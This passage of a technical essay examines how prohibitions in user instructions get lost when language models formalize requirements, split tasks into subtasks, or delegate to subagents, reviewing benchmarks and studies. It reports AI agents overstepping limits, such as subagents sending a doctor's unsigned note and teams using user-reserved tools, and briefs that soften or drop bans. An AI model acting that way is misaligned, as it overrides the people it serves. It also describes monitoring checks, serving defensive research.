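*Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) describes ARTEMIS, a tool built around this idea. A language model splits the requirement into fragments and proposes several readings of each in a restricted form of English that translates exactly into LTL. The user first confirms that the fragments leave nothing out. A solver then looks for a trace that about half of the readings allow and the rest forbid. The user accepts or rejects the trace, which eliminates the readings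 that conflict with the answer, and the process repeats.

ARTEMIS works on one fragment at a time, but whole formulas show the principle:

| Candidate | dock, ward, lab, ward, dock | dock, hall, lobby, lab, ward, dock |
|---|---|---|
| F(lab ∧ F dock) | allowed | allowed |
| F(lab ∧ F dock) ∧ F ward | allowed | allowed |
| F(lab ∧ F dock) ∧ (¬ward U lab) | forbidden | allowed |
| F(lab ∧ F dock) ∧ G ¬ward | forbidden | forbidden |

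The user rejects the first trace, which eliminates the first two candidates. The user then rejects the second trace, which eliminates the third candidate and leaves the correct formula. When each question halves the remaining candidates, n candidates take roughly log₂ n questions, so 1,000 candidates would need about ten.

Mendoza and colleagues tested ARTEMIS on 218 real requirements for systems such as a medical ventilator, an aircraft autopilot and robots in the nuclear industry. ARTEMIS needed at most 11 traces per requirement, while LTLTalk, an earlier tool, needed up to 93. In this comparison, a program answered each question in place of a user, following a formula that an expert had approved, so the results don't show how often a tired or hurried user would accept the wrong trace.

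The method also works only if the right formula is among the candidates. For 14% of the requirements, the language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) produced no acceptable formula in 1,000 attempts. Mendoza and colleagues added the experts' formulas to the candidates before counting traces, but a builder with a new instruction can't do that.

If every candidate lacks the ban, no trace will distinguish them on that point, and the user may never get a question about the ward. The only protection left is the earlier step, where the user confirms that the fragments are complete. Mendoza and colleagues give an example of fragments that a user should reject because they omit the condition "when the pilot is not in control". They regard this step as simple reading comprehension and didn't measure how reliably people do it.

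### A clause-by-clause checklist

Each of these methods can miss a ban that the translator consistently ignores, unless someone goes back to the sentence and looks for it. The following checklist does that directly:

1. In the user's original sentence, mark every "not", "never", "avoid", "unless" and "only", along with similar words such as "without", "except", "until" and "at most".
2. For each marked word, write down what the sentence forbids and when.
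3. Find the part of the formula that forbids it. If there isn't one, reject the formula.
4. Ask a solver for an allowed trace that does the forbidden thing. If it finds one, reject the formula.
5. Match every other part of the formula to words in the sentence, and reject the formula if something is left over.

The errand has one marked word, "never". Here is what steps 3 and 4 find for four possible formulas:

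| Formula | Part for "never enter the ward" | Allowed trace that enters the ward |
|---|---|---|
| F(lab ∧ F dock) | none | dock, ward, lab, ward, dock |
| F(lab ∧ F dock) ∧ F ¬ward | F ¬ward | dock, ward, lab, ward, dock |
| F(lab ∧ F dock ∧ G ¬ward) | G ¬ward | dock, ward, lab, lobby, hall, dock |
| F(lab ∧ F dock) ∧ G ¬ward | G ¬ward | none |

Step 3 is enough to catch the deleted clause, and someone who doesn't know LTL can do it by looking for the word *ward*. The second and third formulas contain a part about staying out of the ward, so checking them requires step 4. Step 5 catches additions such as G ¬hall.

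Marked words don't always match parts of the formula one to one. "Never enter the ward unless a nurse is there" has two marked words but needs only one part, G(¬nurse → ¬ward). "Do not forget to return to the dock" contains a "not" but states a goal. "Only staff may enter the ward" doesn't mention the robot, but it forbids the robot to enter.

A language model can prepare the list. Newcomb and Ochoa asked their models to explain each formula by matching parts of the requirement to parts of the formula, so that people without training in logic could check it. But a model that overlooked the ban while translating may overlook it again while explaining. It is safer to mark the words with an ordinary text search and require an entry for each one.

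Nobody appears to have measured how many lost prohibitions such a checklist catches. The closest test is in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026), which describes Monty, a tool that translates English statements about Java programs into formal ones. Monty turns each candidate back into English, and a language model checks whether every clause of the original has a match in the back-translation, and the reverse. An earlier version compared the two texts as a whole for equivalence, but it was too sensitive to differences in phrasing.

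With a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder, the share of returned answers that were correct rose from 75% to 91.6% on 416 tasks. The number of correct answers hardly changed (312 before, 315 after), so the gain came from withholding incorrect ones. With Claude Opus 4.8, on 96 of the tasks, the share rose only from 90.6% to 92.6%. Monty also tests candidates against the program and asks a simulated user questions, so these gains aren't due to the clause check alone. It accepts any candidate with an average score of at least 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1, which could let through a statement that covers most clauses but not all. For prohibitions, a single unmatched clause should be enough to reject the formula.

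The checklist can miss prohibitions that use none of the marked words, such as "The ward is off limits" or "Keep clear of the ward". A longer word list would catch more of them, but it can't cover every phrasing. The checklist also doesn't check whether *ward* covers the right area on the robot's map. If the map leaves the ward's entrance area out of *ward*, the robot can park there without violating G ¬ward.

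It also misses any prohibition the speaker left unstated. The person who gave the errand didn't say that the robot must not block the fire exit, leave the sample unattended in the hall, or enter the ward's storeroom, which the map lists as a separate place. They may have assumed the robot knew, or told it last week. No comparison between the sentence and the formula can find these prohibitions, because they are in neither. Somebody has to write them down as standing rules and join them to every formula with "and".

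## Keeping a prohibition when a language model splits a task into subtasks

Many planners never produce a formula for a solver to check. In these planners, a language model turns the user's sentence directly into a list of things to do, which has no natural place for a prohibition.

SayCan, an early planner of this kind, shows the problem. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, used it to control a kitchen robot with a fixed list of skills, such as "pick up the sponge". It works one step at a time:

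1. A language model estimates how likely each skill is to be the right next step for the instruction.
2. A second model estimates how likely the robot is to succeed at that skill in its current situation.
3. The program multiplies the two numbers, and the robot carries out the skill with the highest product.
4. The program adds that skill to the prompt and repeats the process until the best option is "done".

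A prohibition can lower the score of a forbidden skill, but it can't become a step, because the list contains only things to do.

Ahn and colleagues found that SayCan did poorly on requests such as "bring me a snack that isn't an apple", but improved when the language model first wrote a short explanation. When a user wanted a fruit-flavored drink without caffeine, the model wrote that it would bring the lime soda, and all the steps that followed involved lime soda. The model could satisfy that prohibition by choosing an object once, but "never enter the ward" is harder because it applies to every movement.

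In *LLM-Planner* (2022), a language model wrote a high-level plan, and a separate low-level planner turned it into movements. According to *SAFEMIND* (2025), a study of safety in robot planners, most agents now have this two-part structure. A prohibition can be lost between the two parts because the language model receives the user's sentence, while the low-level planner, which chooses the route, may receive only a subtask.

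Some current formats leave very little room for a prohibition. The planner prompt in *SGG-ReflAct* (2026) requires exactly four sub-goals for each household task, and each must be an outcome to achieve, written as a short command that starts with a verb. "Avoid the ward" starts with a verb but isn't an outcome, and it would use up one of the four sub-goals.

A format that allows the word "not" can still lose a prohibition. In one of the formats in *Meta-Ctrl* (2026), each step is a set of facts to bring about, and the planner can negate any of them. "Not stained", for example, means the robot should clean something. But "not inside the ward" would also be a state to reach, like F ¬ward, and the robot at the dock has already reached it.

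Other designs avoid the problem by keeping the prohibition outside the list. The prompt in *HiPER* (2026) repeats the user's whole task at every step, next to the current subgoal, so the model can still read a prohibition that the subgoal omits. *Constraints-of-Thought* (2025) turns constraints into limits on which actions the planner may consider, and notes that language-model planners typically lack such limits.

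### Every subtask succeeds and the robot still crosses the ward

Suppose a planner splits the errand into three subtasks and leaves out "never enter the ward". A low-level planner then finds the shortest route for each one:

| Subtask | Route | Completed | Enters the ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Take the sample to the lab | dock, ward, lab | yes | yes |
| 2. Hand over the sample | lab | yes | no |
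| 3. Return to the dock | lab, ward, dock | yes | yes |

Anyone who checks the subtasks will count three successes. Adding "without entering the ward" to the first subtask fixes only the outward trip, and the robot still goes through the ward on the way back.

Goals and prohibitions behave differently when a planner divides a task, because each subtask produces one part of the trace:

- F lab ("eventually in the lab") is true of the whole trace if *at least one* part includes the lab.
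- G ¬ward ("never in the ward") is true of the whole trace only if *every* part stays out of the ward.

A planner can assign a goal to a single subtask, but it has to copy a prohibition into every subtask that gives the robot a chance to break it. Handing over the sample inside the lab gives the robot no such chance, so that subtask can omit the prohibition.

The number of copies matters. If each of n subtasks keeps the clause with probability p, and the omissions are independent, then all of them keep it with probability pⁿ:

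| Chance that each subtask keeps the clause | 4 subtasks | 8 subtasks | 16 subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 81% | 66% | 44% |
| 99% | 96% | 92% | 85% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 98.4% |

Eight is a realistic number, since the household tasks in *ALFRED* (2019), a widely used benchmark, average 7.5 sub-goals. For all eight copies to survive 99% of the time, each must survive about 99.87% of the time.

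Independence is a strong assumption, though. The same average of 95% per subtask is compatible with quite different results for whole plans:

| How the omissions are spread over plans with eight subtasks | All eight keep the clause |
|---|---|
| 5% of plans lack it in every subtask | 95% |
| Each subtask loses it independently | 66% |
| 40% of plans lack it in exactly one subtask | 60% |

The top and bottom rows are the extremes. A model that writes the whole list at once probably writes similar steps, which would bring the result closer to 95%. But it might also mention the ward on the outward trip and leave the ban implicit for the return, which would bring the result closer to 60%. None of the studies in this section measured which is more common.

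The simplest remedy is to have the planner write the prohibition once, in a separate field, and have an ordinary program attach it to every subtask. The model then has to include the prohibition only once, rather than in each of eight subtasks.

A model can meet most individual requirements while most of its plans still break at least one. *CARL* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which a model must produce an itinerary that meets common-sense requirements and the user's own. GPT-4o met 84.7% of the individual common-sense requirements, but only 31.1% of its itineraries met all of them. These requirements differ from one another, but a similar gap can arise when one prohibition is copied into several subtasks, because breaking it in any subtask breaks it for the whole task.

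Qi and colleagues also trained a small model to be more sensitive to constraints. During training, their program compares the probabilities the model assigns to a plan with and without the constraints in the prompt, much like the retention test described earlier. The more the constraints change those probabilities, the higher the reward. Alone, this reward could also favor changes in the wrong direction, such as visiting the ward *because* the prompt mentions it, so they combine it with a reward for correct plans. The share of itineraries that met every requirement rose from 45.0% with ordinary training to 56.1%.

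### Prohibitions that copying cannot preserve

Copying the prohibition exactly into every subtask is enough to enforce "never enter the ward", but with some other prohibitions the whole run can break the rule even when every subtask obeys its copy.

| Prohibition | What the subtasks do | What the next subtask needs instead of a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Visit the ward at most twice in total | Three deliveries pass through the ward once each | The number of visits left |
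| Do not use both keys | One subtask uses key A and a later one uses key B | After key A: "Do not use key B" |
| Stay out of the ward after you have been to the lab | One ends at the lab, and a later one goes lobby, hall, dock, ward | After the lab: "Stay out of the ward" |

If each of eight subtasks has its own copy of a two-visit limit, the robot could enter the ward 16 times without any subtask breaking its copy. Likewise, each booking for a trip can be within the budget while the total is far above it.

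Copying fails for these prohibitions because they depend on what has already happened, and each copy starts afresh. Each subtask should instead receive what remains of the prohibition after the earlier subtasks. After one visit to the ward, "at most twice" becomes "at most once more". Copying works for G ¬ward because what remains is always G ¬ward.

If subtasks run at the same time, the planner can't work out in advance how much of the allowance will remain for each, so it has to divide the allowance itself. It could give two subtasks one visit each and ban the others from the ward, or decide at the start that no subtask may use key B. Both choices keep the prohibition but rule out some permitted runs, such as one subtask visiting the ward twice.

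*SAFEMIND* has some evidence that splitting a task is especially risky when a rule connects several steps. Its benchmark scores safety separately from success. One group of 750 tasks comes with an explicit requirement, such as pouring oil into the pan no more than two steps after switching on the stove. Another 498 tasks contain subtasks that are dangerous in the wrong order, and the agent has to work out the right one. The planners in this table all used GPT-4o:

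| | Explicit requirement: safe | Explicit requirement: successful | Safe order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 89.7% | 96.8% | 61.1% |
| LLM-Planner | 80.9% | 98.8% | 58.8% |
| Plan-and-Act | 82.9% | 99.2% | 67.3% |
| MLDT | 37.6% | 87.5% | 15.1% |

MLDT splits a task at three levels and plans each subgoal independently. When the instruction itself was dangerous, it was safer than GPT-4o alone (safe in 25.6% of cases, compared with 10.3%). Its safety problems were with order and explicit requirements, where safety often depends on how the steps fit together. *SAFEMIND* links MLDT's lower success rate to subgoals that overlap or conflict. For the safety problems, it points to time limits, because a limit of "two steps" changes meaning when each step in the plan becomes several actions.

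Many of the explicit requirements are deadlines rather than prohibitions. Another language model, GPT-4, judged the results. The scores also don't show whether MLDT left the requirement out of its subgoals or included it and broke it anyway.

### Left out of the plan, or stated and then broken

That distinction matters because the two failures need different repairs.

| | The run obeys the prohibition | The run breaks it |
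|---|---|---|
| The plan states it | Kept and followed | Stated and then broken |
| The plan leaves it out | Obeyed by luck | Lost |

If the plan omits the clause, the builder has to change the planner or its output format. If the plan includes the clause and the robot still enters the ward, copying the clause more reliably won't help, and the builder has to add something that stops the robot. To tell which happened, the builder needs to save the text of the plan as well as the log of the run.

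The distinction also depends on how detailed the steps are. "Go to the lab" leaves the route open, so the plan has to state the ban. "Move to the hall, move to the lobby, move to the lab" already avoids the ward, so the plan doesn't need to state it. If a detailed list does pass through the ward, we can't tell from the list alone whether the planner overlooked the ban or tried to follow it and failed. Most of the studies that follow test planners that write detailed steps.

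### What one added sentence does to a plan

Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, measured how much harder planning becomes when the user adds a single sentence. Their benchmark, CoPE, has two settings. In BlocksWorld, a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks. In CoinCollector, an agent looks for a coin in a house. The researchers wrote 100 constraints for each setting, in four categories:

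- Initial constraints change the starting position, for example by putting all the blocks on the table.
- Goal constraints change what the robot should achieve.
- Action constraints limit what it may do, as in "Do not stack block1 on top of block2".
- State constraints limit the situations it may create, for example by never allowing a stack more than one block high.

The models either wrote the list of actions themselves or described the problem in one of four formal languages and left the planning to a solver. PDDL, the standard language for planning problems, lists the possible actions with their conditions and effects. PDDL3 adds a section for constraints on the whole plan. The other two were SMT, a general format for logical problems, and LTL. A plan counted as correct if it passed a check against a handwritten description of the problem and its constraint.

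These are the results for Gemini-3-Flash, the strongest model they tested:

| | BlocksWorld: without → with constraint | CoinCollector: without → with constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Plan written directly | 98% → 59% | 93% → 57% |
| PDDL, all at once | 97% → 60% | 90% → 52% |
| PDDL, constraint added in a second step | 97% → 74% | 88% → 57% |
| PDDL3, all at once | 95% → 58% | 93% → 48% |
| SMT, all at once | 42% → 24% | 75% → 40% |
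| LTL | not tested | 97% → 36% |

Huang and colleagues describe Gemini's drop as around 30%, but it lost 39 and 36 percentage points when it wrote plans directly. The added sentence often cut other models' scores by half or more. Qwen3-32B, for example, fell from 61% to 28% in BlocksWorld. When the researchers replaced all the BlocksWorld terms with meaningless names, Gemini's score for directly written plans fell from 88% to 25%, so some of its ability to handle constraints may depend on familiar wording.

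The errors in PDDL3 are the most relevant to lost prohibitions. The language has a place made for them. A ban on the ward could look like this:

```
(:constraints (always (not (at robot ward))))
```

Yet after the models had a chance to correct their syntax, a missing or incorrect constraints section was among the most common remaining errors. A PDDL3 file without that section is still valid, so the solver plans a route through the ward. A separate section for the prohibition therefore isn't enough if the model can omit it.

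Asking for the constraint separately helped Gemini, as the third row of the table shows. The model first described the problem without the constraint, and was then asked to change the description to satisfy the constraint. The second request deals only with the constraint, which probably makes it harder to overlook. But the method didn't help every model.

The handwritten solution for "Do not stack block1 on top of block2" also suggests a good way to state the ban once instead of copying it into each step of the plan. It adds a condition to the action "stack", and the solver checks that condition whenever it considers stacking one block on another.

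CoPE doesn't measure how often prohibitions are lost. Many of its constraints are new goals or obligations, and Huang and colleagues leave negation, conjunction and ambiguity in constraints to future work. Some constraints are "do not" sentences, but they have no separate score. A plan can also fail for reasons unrelated to the constraint, such as a syntax error.

Some plans may have passed by luck. In the problem Huang and colleagues print for "Do not stack block1 on top of block2", the arm has to move block1 out of the way once and can put it on the table. A planner that ignored the ban would probably do that anyway. They acknowledge that a correct plan can come from an incorrect description. They found no such cases in 20 samples, but by the formula used earlier for clean test results, that is still compatible with a rate of about 14%.

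### Plans that reach the goal and break the rule

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SLoSa*, built a test that planners can't easily pass by luck. They solve each problem without any constraint, then add a constraint and keep the problem only if the original plan breaks the constraint and another plan satisfies it. In one household example, a robot has to put salmon in the fridge, and the added rule is that it must open the fridge before picking up the fish. The errand would also qualify, because the trip through the ward breaks the ban and the robot could go around the ward instead. It wouldn't qualify in the building where the ward is at the end of a side corridor, because the original plan wouldn't go through the ward.

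They used such problems to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, and compared the result with two other sets of training plans. All three versions had the constraint in the prompt when the researchers tested them on 200 prompts:

| Training plans | Reached the goal | Of those, broke the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 17.5% | 80.0% |
| Constraints, half of which change the plan | 56.0% | 5.4% |
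| Constraints, all of which change the plan | 59.5% | 0.8% |

In the first row, 28 of the 35 plans that reached the goal broke a rule in the prompt. A model trained only to reach goals can apparently learn to ignore the rest of the instruction. The second row suggests that training with constraints mostly fixes this problem, even if many of the constraints don't affect the plan.

Xu and colleagues also prompted two large models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, without training them. The recorded violation rates were only 0.5% and 0%, respectively, but these rates count plans that were never tested for safety. The program that classifies failures checks whether each action is possible before it checks the constraint, and it stops at the first failed check. Of GPT-5.6 Sol's 200 plans, 146 contained an impossible action, so the program never tested them for safety. Of the 54 that could run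 to the end, one broke the constraint. Claude Sonnet 5 had 69 plans that could run to the end, and none broke it. Zero out of 69 is still a good result, but it is compatible with a violation rate of about 4%.

The same effect can make a planner look less safe as it improves. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGen-LLM*, trained Mistral-7B on BlocksWorld problems with safety constraints and counted its failures after each stage:

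| | Correct and safe plans | Plans that broke a safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0% | 2% |
| After learning from example plans | 66% | 10% |
| After further training with rewards | 82% | 4% |

The untrained model had the lowest violation rate because nearly all its plans failed before they could break a constraint. A fairer measure is the violation rate among plans that could run to the end.

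Fan and colleagues also varied how they wrote the problems. They trained a larger model, Qwen3-14B, only on PDDL3 and tested it on 200 problems. One of its plans (0.5%) broke a safety constraint when the problems were written in PDDL3, and eight (4.0%) did when the same problems were written in ordinary English. These counts are small, but they suggest that builders should test a planner with the kind of input users will provide.

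In another test, the researchers had a real robot arm carry out a plan that broke a rule about stacking order, and the blocks collided. The trained model's plan followed the rule and completed the same task without a collision.

### Putting the prohibition on the map

For prohibitions about places, a builder can leave the list of subtasks alone and change the map. Seffo, Djuhera and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Do That!*, did this with a method called STPR. A language model turns the user's "what not to do" into a short Python function that answers one question about any point in the building: is it forbidden? For the ward, the function might be:

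```python
def is_in_constraints_ward(x, y, z):
    return 10 < x < 20 and 0 < y < 8
```

The program uses this function to add imaginary obstacles to its map of the ward. An ordinary route-finding algorithm then avoids them as it would walls. The ban applies to every route on the map, so no subtask has to mention it.

The researchers tested STPR in a simulated house, ten times in each of four situations. They compared it with ordinary route-finding, which never received the ban, and with two language models that drew the route themselves on an annotated picture of the house.

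| | Ordinary route-finding | GPT-4o | o3-mini-high | STPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out of a security camera's view | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Avoid a hidden hole | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stay out of the kitchen while an animal is there | 0% | 0% | 10% | 100% |
| Keep a safe distance from a fire | 0% | 0% | 10% | 100% |

Ordinary route-finding scored zero because the natural route went through the forbidden area every time, so no method could succeed by luck. In the camera and kitchen tests, no permitted route existed, and the correct answer was to report that. Some of the language models' routes failed because they went through walls, not because they broke the prohibition. Both models are now old.

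STPR still depends on the model correctly translating the user's sentence into a function. If the model gets the ward's coordinates wrong, the robot will drive through part of the ward. Seffo and colleagues found that a given model wrote working functions either every time or never, and the smallest one they tried, with a billion parameters, never did. The obstacle points also have to be close enough together. With 100 points instead of 1,000, the robot passed through the camera's view in every run.

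The method treats the map as fixed while the robot plans, which works for "never enter the ward". For "stay out while visitors are there", the program would have to redraw the obstacles whenever visitors came or went. For "at most two visits", something would have to count the robot's visits and close the ward after the second.

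## What happens to prohibitions when agents delegate to other agents

A list of subtasks often stays with the program that wrote it, which can still look up the user's instruction. A subagent usually can't, because the managing agent normally sends it only the brief.

Suppose a managing agent receives the errand and leaves the driving to a subagent. It could write any of these briefs:

```
Keeps the ban    Take the sample from the dock to the lab and come back.
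                 Never enter the ward.

Omits it         Take the sample from the dock to the lab and come back.
                 Keep the trip short and report when you are done.

Softens it       Take the sample from the dock to the lab and come back.
                 Try to keep out of the ward, but the lab is in a hurry.
```

A subagent whose brief omits the ban will drive through the ward because that is the shortest route. The softened brief leaves the decision to the subagent, which could reasonably conclude that the lab's hurry matters more.

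Standing instructions can fill some of the gap. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users can write permanent rules in a file called CLAUDE.md, which most subagents load when they start. But according to Anthropic's documentation, two of the built-in subagents, Explore and Plan, skip the file to keep research fast and cheap. If the ban is only in that file, the Plan subagent won't receive it unless the brief repeats it. Subagents also lack the tool for asking the user a question, so they can't check with the person who gave the order about the ward.

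### How a handoff turns a requirement into a suggestion

Sun and colleagues, whose example of the missing security approval appeared earlier, tested which kinds of handoff weaken a prohibition. They invented office tasks such as exporting customer data, sharing a restricted document and changing an audit log. In every task, an approval is missing and the agent must not act until somebody grants it. Each run had three steps:

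1. A reviewing agent reads the full policy and identifies the missing approval. It did so in all 1,296 runs of the main experiment, so any loss happened later.
2. A model writes a handoff note.
3. Another agent reads the note and the goal, but not the policy, and chooses an action from a list. Its instructions are to treat the note as authoritative, which means choosing a safe alternative if the note contains an order to stop, and carrying on if it contains only a caveat.

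A complete note tells the next agent to stop and names the missing approval, the person who can grant it, and a safe alternative. The researchers call a constraint "deactivated" if the note turns it into a caveat, postpones it, leaves it out, or lacks a part that the next agent needs. This term covers more than lost prohibitions, because a constraint can also count as deactivated when the note orders a stop but names no alternative.

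The table shows the main kinds of handoff, each with an example based on the rule "Stay out of the ward until a nurse approves".

| Handoff | Example | Deactivated | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct copy (control) | "Stop. A nurse must approve first. Until then, go around." | 0% | 0% |
| Ownership deferral | "Whoever drives should sort out any approval for the ward." | 76.7% | 60.8% |
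| Multihop compression | Several summaries in a row, ending in "Route passes the ward." | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Compression that keeps the four parts as headings | "Status: stop. Missing: nurse's approval. …" | 27.8% | 0% |
| Plan assimilation | "The plan is to go through the ward. Approval to be added." | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Deadline assimilation | "The lab closes at five. Approval is still open." | 34.2% | 28.3% |
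| Repeated low-risk framing | "Everyone agrees that a quick crossing is low risk." | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Precedent substitution | "A nurse approved a similar trip last week." | 38.3% | 24.2% |

Multihop compression damaged almost every note but led to about half as many forbidden actions as ownership deferral, so the amount of damage is a poor predictor of forbidden actions. A note that leaves the next agent to sort out the approval may be worse than a vague one because it sounds like permission to decide.

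These percentages measure the effect of each kind of wording, but not how often a managing agent would choose it, because the researchers set up the conditions that produced it. One model simulated the "several summaries in a row" by writing the whole chain in a single response. In a smaller test with AutoGen and LangGraph, two widely used frameworks for connecting agents, the ranking was reversed, with multihop compression leading to a forbidden action in 13 of 16 runs and ownership deferral in 11 of 16.

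A separate comparison used more ordinary summaries, each tested in 48 runs. A light summary deactivated the constraint in 25% of runs and never led to a forbidden action. A "normal handoff" with two simulated steps deactivated it in every run and led to a forbidden action in 54.2% of them.

They also tried putting single parts back into damaged notes, with 64 runs for each repair:

| Part restored | Forbidden action |
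|---|---|
| None | 81.2% |
| The missing approval | 73.4% |
| The person who can grant it | 21.9% |
| The safe alternative | 10.9% |
| The order to stop | 0% |
| All four | 0% |

Naming the missing approval hardly helped, while the order to stop was enough by itself. This is partly because the acting agent had been instructed to obey orders to stop and ignore caveats. Even so, the result suggests that a brief should state the prohibition as an instruction, such as "Do not enter the ward", rather than give only a fact that the next agent has to interpret, such as "No nurse has approved the ward".

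The acting agent can also make up for a bad note. When Sun and colleagues left the notes unchanged but told the acting agent to check for authorisation, the rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%. The notes were still damaged, so any other agent that relied on them without such a check would face the same risk.

### How often teams of agents lose a restriction

*MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the agents write the briefs themselves. Its benchmark contains 600 ordinary tasks in areas such as finance, healthcare and customer support. Each task asks for some preparation and reserves certain actions for the user. For example, an agent may have to draft a referral letter but leave the faxing to the user, even though it has a tool for faxing. Nobody tries to trick the agents, so the only pressure on them is to finish the task.

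They compared nine ways of organising the work:

- a single agent with all the tools,
- networks of two, four or eight equal agents that can pass work to one another,
- hierarchies with one, two or three levels below the top agent, where each supervisor has two subagents and only the lowest agents use the tools during delegation,
- a four-agent network and a two-level hierarchy in which the agents have specialised roles.

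Five of the six teams used the same model for every agent. The sixth used GPT-5.6 Sol as the lead agent and the much cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano for the others, which is a natural way to save money.

A run counts as a "constraint loss" if the user's main restriction is weakened or missing in what an agent receives before it acts, even if that agent then does nothing wrong. A language model judged which runs had constraint losses, and in a check against human labels it found 83% of them. Unauthorised actions were easier to measure because a program could search the log for the reserved tools.

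These averages cover the eight arrangements with more than one agent. The last two columns give results for the same teams with a check against the user's original request. The check is explained below.

| Team | Constraint loss | Unauthorised action | Loss, with check | Action, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol leading GPT-5.4 Nano | 47.1% | 12.5% | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.7% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
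| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 6.8% | 9.5% | 4.3% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.7% | 7.2% | 1.9% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 1.2% | 5.2% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 1.1% | 8.6% | 1.4% | 3.1% |

The Qwen figure of 1.1% may be too low. It implies about 55 losses in 4,800 runs, but the paper's breakdown of where the losses happened lists 733, or about 15%. The breakdown also disagrees with the table for DeepSeek, and perhaps for the all-Sol team. It lists 715 losses for Sol, which is about 15% of 4,800 runs but 44.7% of 1,600, so Sol may have run only a third of the tasks. The breakdown and table agree for the other three teams, including the mixed team at 47.1% and Nano at 1.2%, so the range from about 1% to 47% stands.

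GPT-5.6 Sol lost the restriction far more often than the small, cheap Nano. In 92% of the cases where Sol lost it, the restriction was already weakened or missing at the first handoff, where the lead agent restates the task. This happened even though every supervisor's instructions required a brief with fixed headings, including "user authorization boundary".

One such brief concerned a cardiology note that a doctor wanted to sign before it went back to the referring doctor. Sol's instructions, about 1,700 characters long, asked for the note to be marked for signature but never forbade sending it. Three Nano workers each sent the note to the referring doctor, released it to the patient and filed it in an outside record system.

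#### Losing the ban and breaking it

Teams that lose a restriction about equally often can differ widely in how often they take unauthorised actions. Teams made up entirely of Sol lost the restriction in nearly half of their runs but almost never did anything forbidden. With Nano workers below it, Sol lost the restriction about as often, but the rate of unauthorised actions in the hierarchies rose from 1.0% to 24.9%, an increase that testing Sol alone would not have revealed.

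Agents also broke restrictions that the judge considered intact. In the three-level hierarchy, Gemini teams took an unauthorised action in 23.0% of runs, but the judge found a constraint loss in only 1.0%, so this happened in at least 22% of runs. The judge misses some losses, but probably not that many. Most of these cases look more like the "stated and then broken" failures discussed earlier, and a better brief might not prevent them.

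Hierarchies seem to make both kinds of failure more dangerous. Averaged over the five single-model teams, unauthorised actions occurred in 0.4% of runs with one agent, 0.7% in networks of equals and 11.7% in hierarchies. Going from one level to three raised the rate from 2.7% to 19.8%, while the share of completed tasks rose by only 4.6 percentage points. A builder who measured only completed tasks would still choose the deepest hierarchy. The deeper hierarchies didn't lose the restriction more often, but they had more agents that could break it.

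#### Checking actions against the original request

The check in the table is a simple monitor, because no brief can change its rules. Before work starts, a separate agent reads the user's request and the list of tools, and writes one rule for each tool: allowed now, allowed after the user approves, or never allowed. Each time an agent tries to use a tool, the program compares the attempt with that tool's rule.

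With the check, unauthorised actions fell in all six teams. Task completion dropped by at most 4.5 percentage points, and the teams used 7% to 19% more tokens (the pieces of text that models process and providers charge for). Most of the remaining unauthorised actions happened because a program stood in for the user and approved every request for confirmation. When Xu and colleagues rescored the same runs as if the user had always refused, unauthorised actions fell to 0.1% or less.

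Policy text in the prompts may explain some or all of the drop in constraint loss, from about 45% to 1% for Sol. Agents in the checked runs received this text, and it could have put the restriction back into their context even if the program never blocked anything.

Xu and colleagues also tried passing the rules down the hierarchy with the briefs. Each agent could tighten the rules for its subagents but not loosen them. This almost eliminated unauthorised actions, but it blocked up to 54.5% of the tool uses that the task required and reduced task completion by up to 36.3 points. The managing agents couldn't foresee what their subagents would need, so they forbade too much. Passing on the user's rule unchanged would avoid that particular problem.

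### One ban and 155 briefs

According to Anthropic, a Claude subagent can start subagents of its own, so a single prompt can grow into a tree of agents unless the developer limits the depth. The number of briefs then grows quickly. Suppose a top agent has five subagents, each of those has five, and each of those has five more. If every brief keeps the ban with probability 99%, given that its writer had it, the result is:

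| Level below the top agent | Briefs | Chance that an agent at this level has the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 99% |
| 2 | 25 | 0.99² ≈ 98% |
| 3 | 125 | 0.99³ ≈ 97% |

About 97% of the lowest agents still have the ban, which sounds reassuring. But the copying argument for subtasks applies here too, because a single agent without the ban is enough to break it. The chance that all 155 briefs keep it is

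0.99¹⁵⁵ ≈ 0.21

So in about four hierarchies out of five, at least one agent works without the ban. Other retention rates give:

| Each brief keeps the ban | One of the lowest agents has it | All 155 briefs have it | Average number of lowest agents without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 0.04% | 18 |
| 99% | 97% | 21% | 3.7 |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 86% | 0.4 |
| 99.99% | 99.97% | 98.5% | 0.04 |

To make it 99% likely that every brief keeps the ban, each one could fail only about once in 15,000 times.

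The 21% figure depends on the assumptions that losses are independent and that a lost ban never comes back lower down. Real losses probably cluster. If each managing agent drafts one text and uses it for all five subagents, there are only 31 separate chances to lose the ban, and the figure rises from 21% to 73%. But each loss then does more harm. If the top agent's draft omits the ban, all 155 agents below it work without the ban.

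The benchmark by Xu and colleagues gives a rough idea of realistic rates. Its three-level hierarchy needs at least 14 downward briefs. GPT-5.4 Nano lost the restriction in 2.7% of runs, which would mean that each brief kept it about 99.8% of the time. At that rate, the restriction would survive all 155 briefs 74% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol lost it in 50.5% of runs, which corresponds to each brief keeping it about 95% of the time, as in the top row of the table. These estimates again treat losses as independent, although most of Sol's came at the first handoff.

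### When the person's ban binds only the top agent

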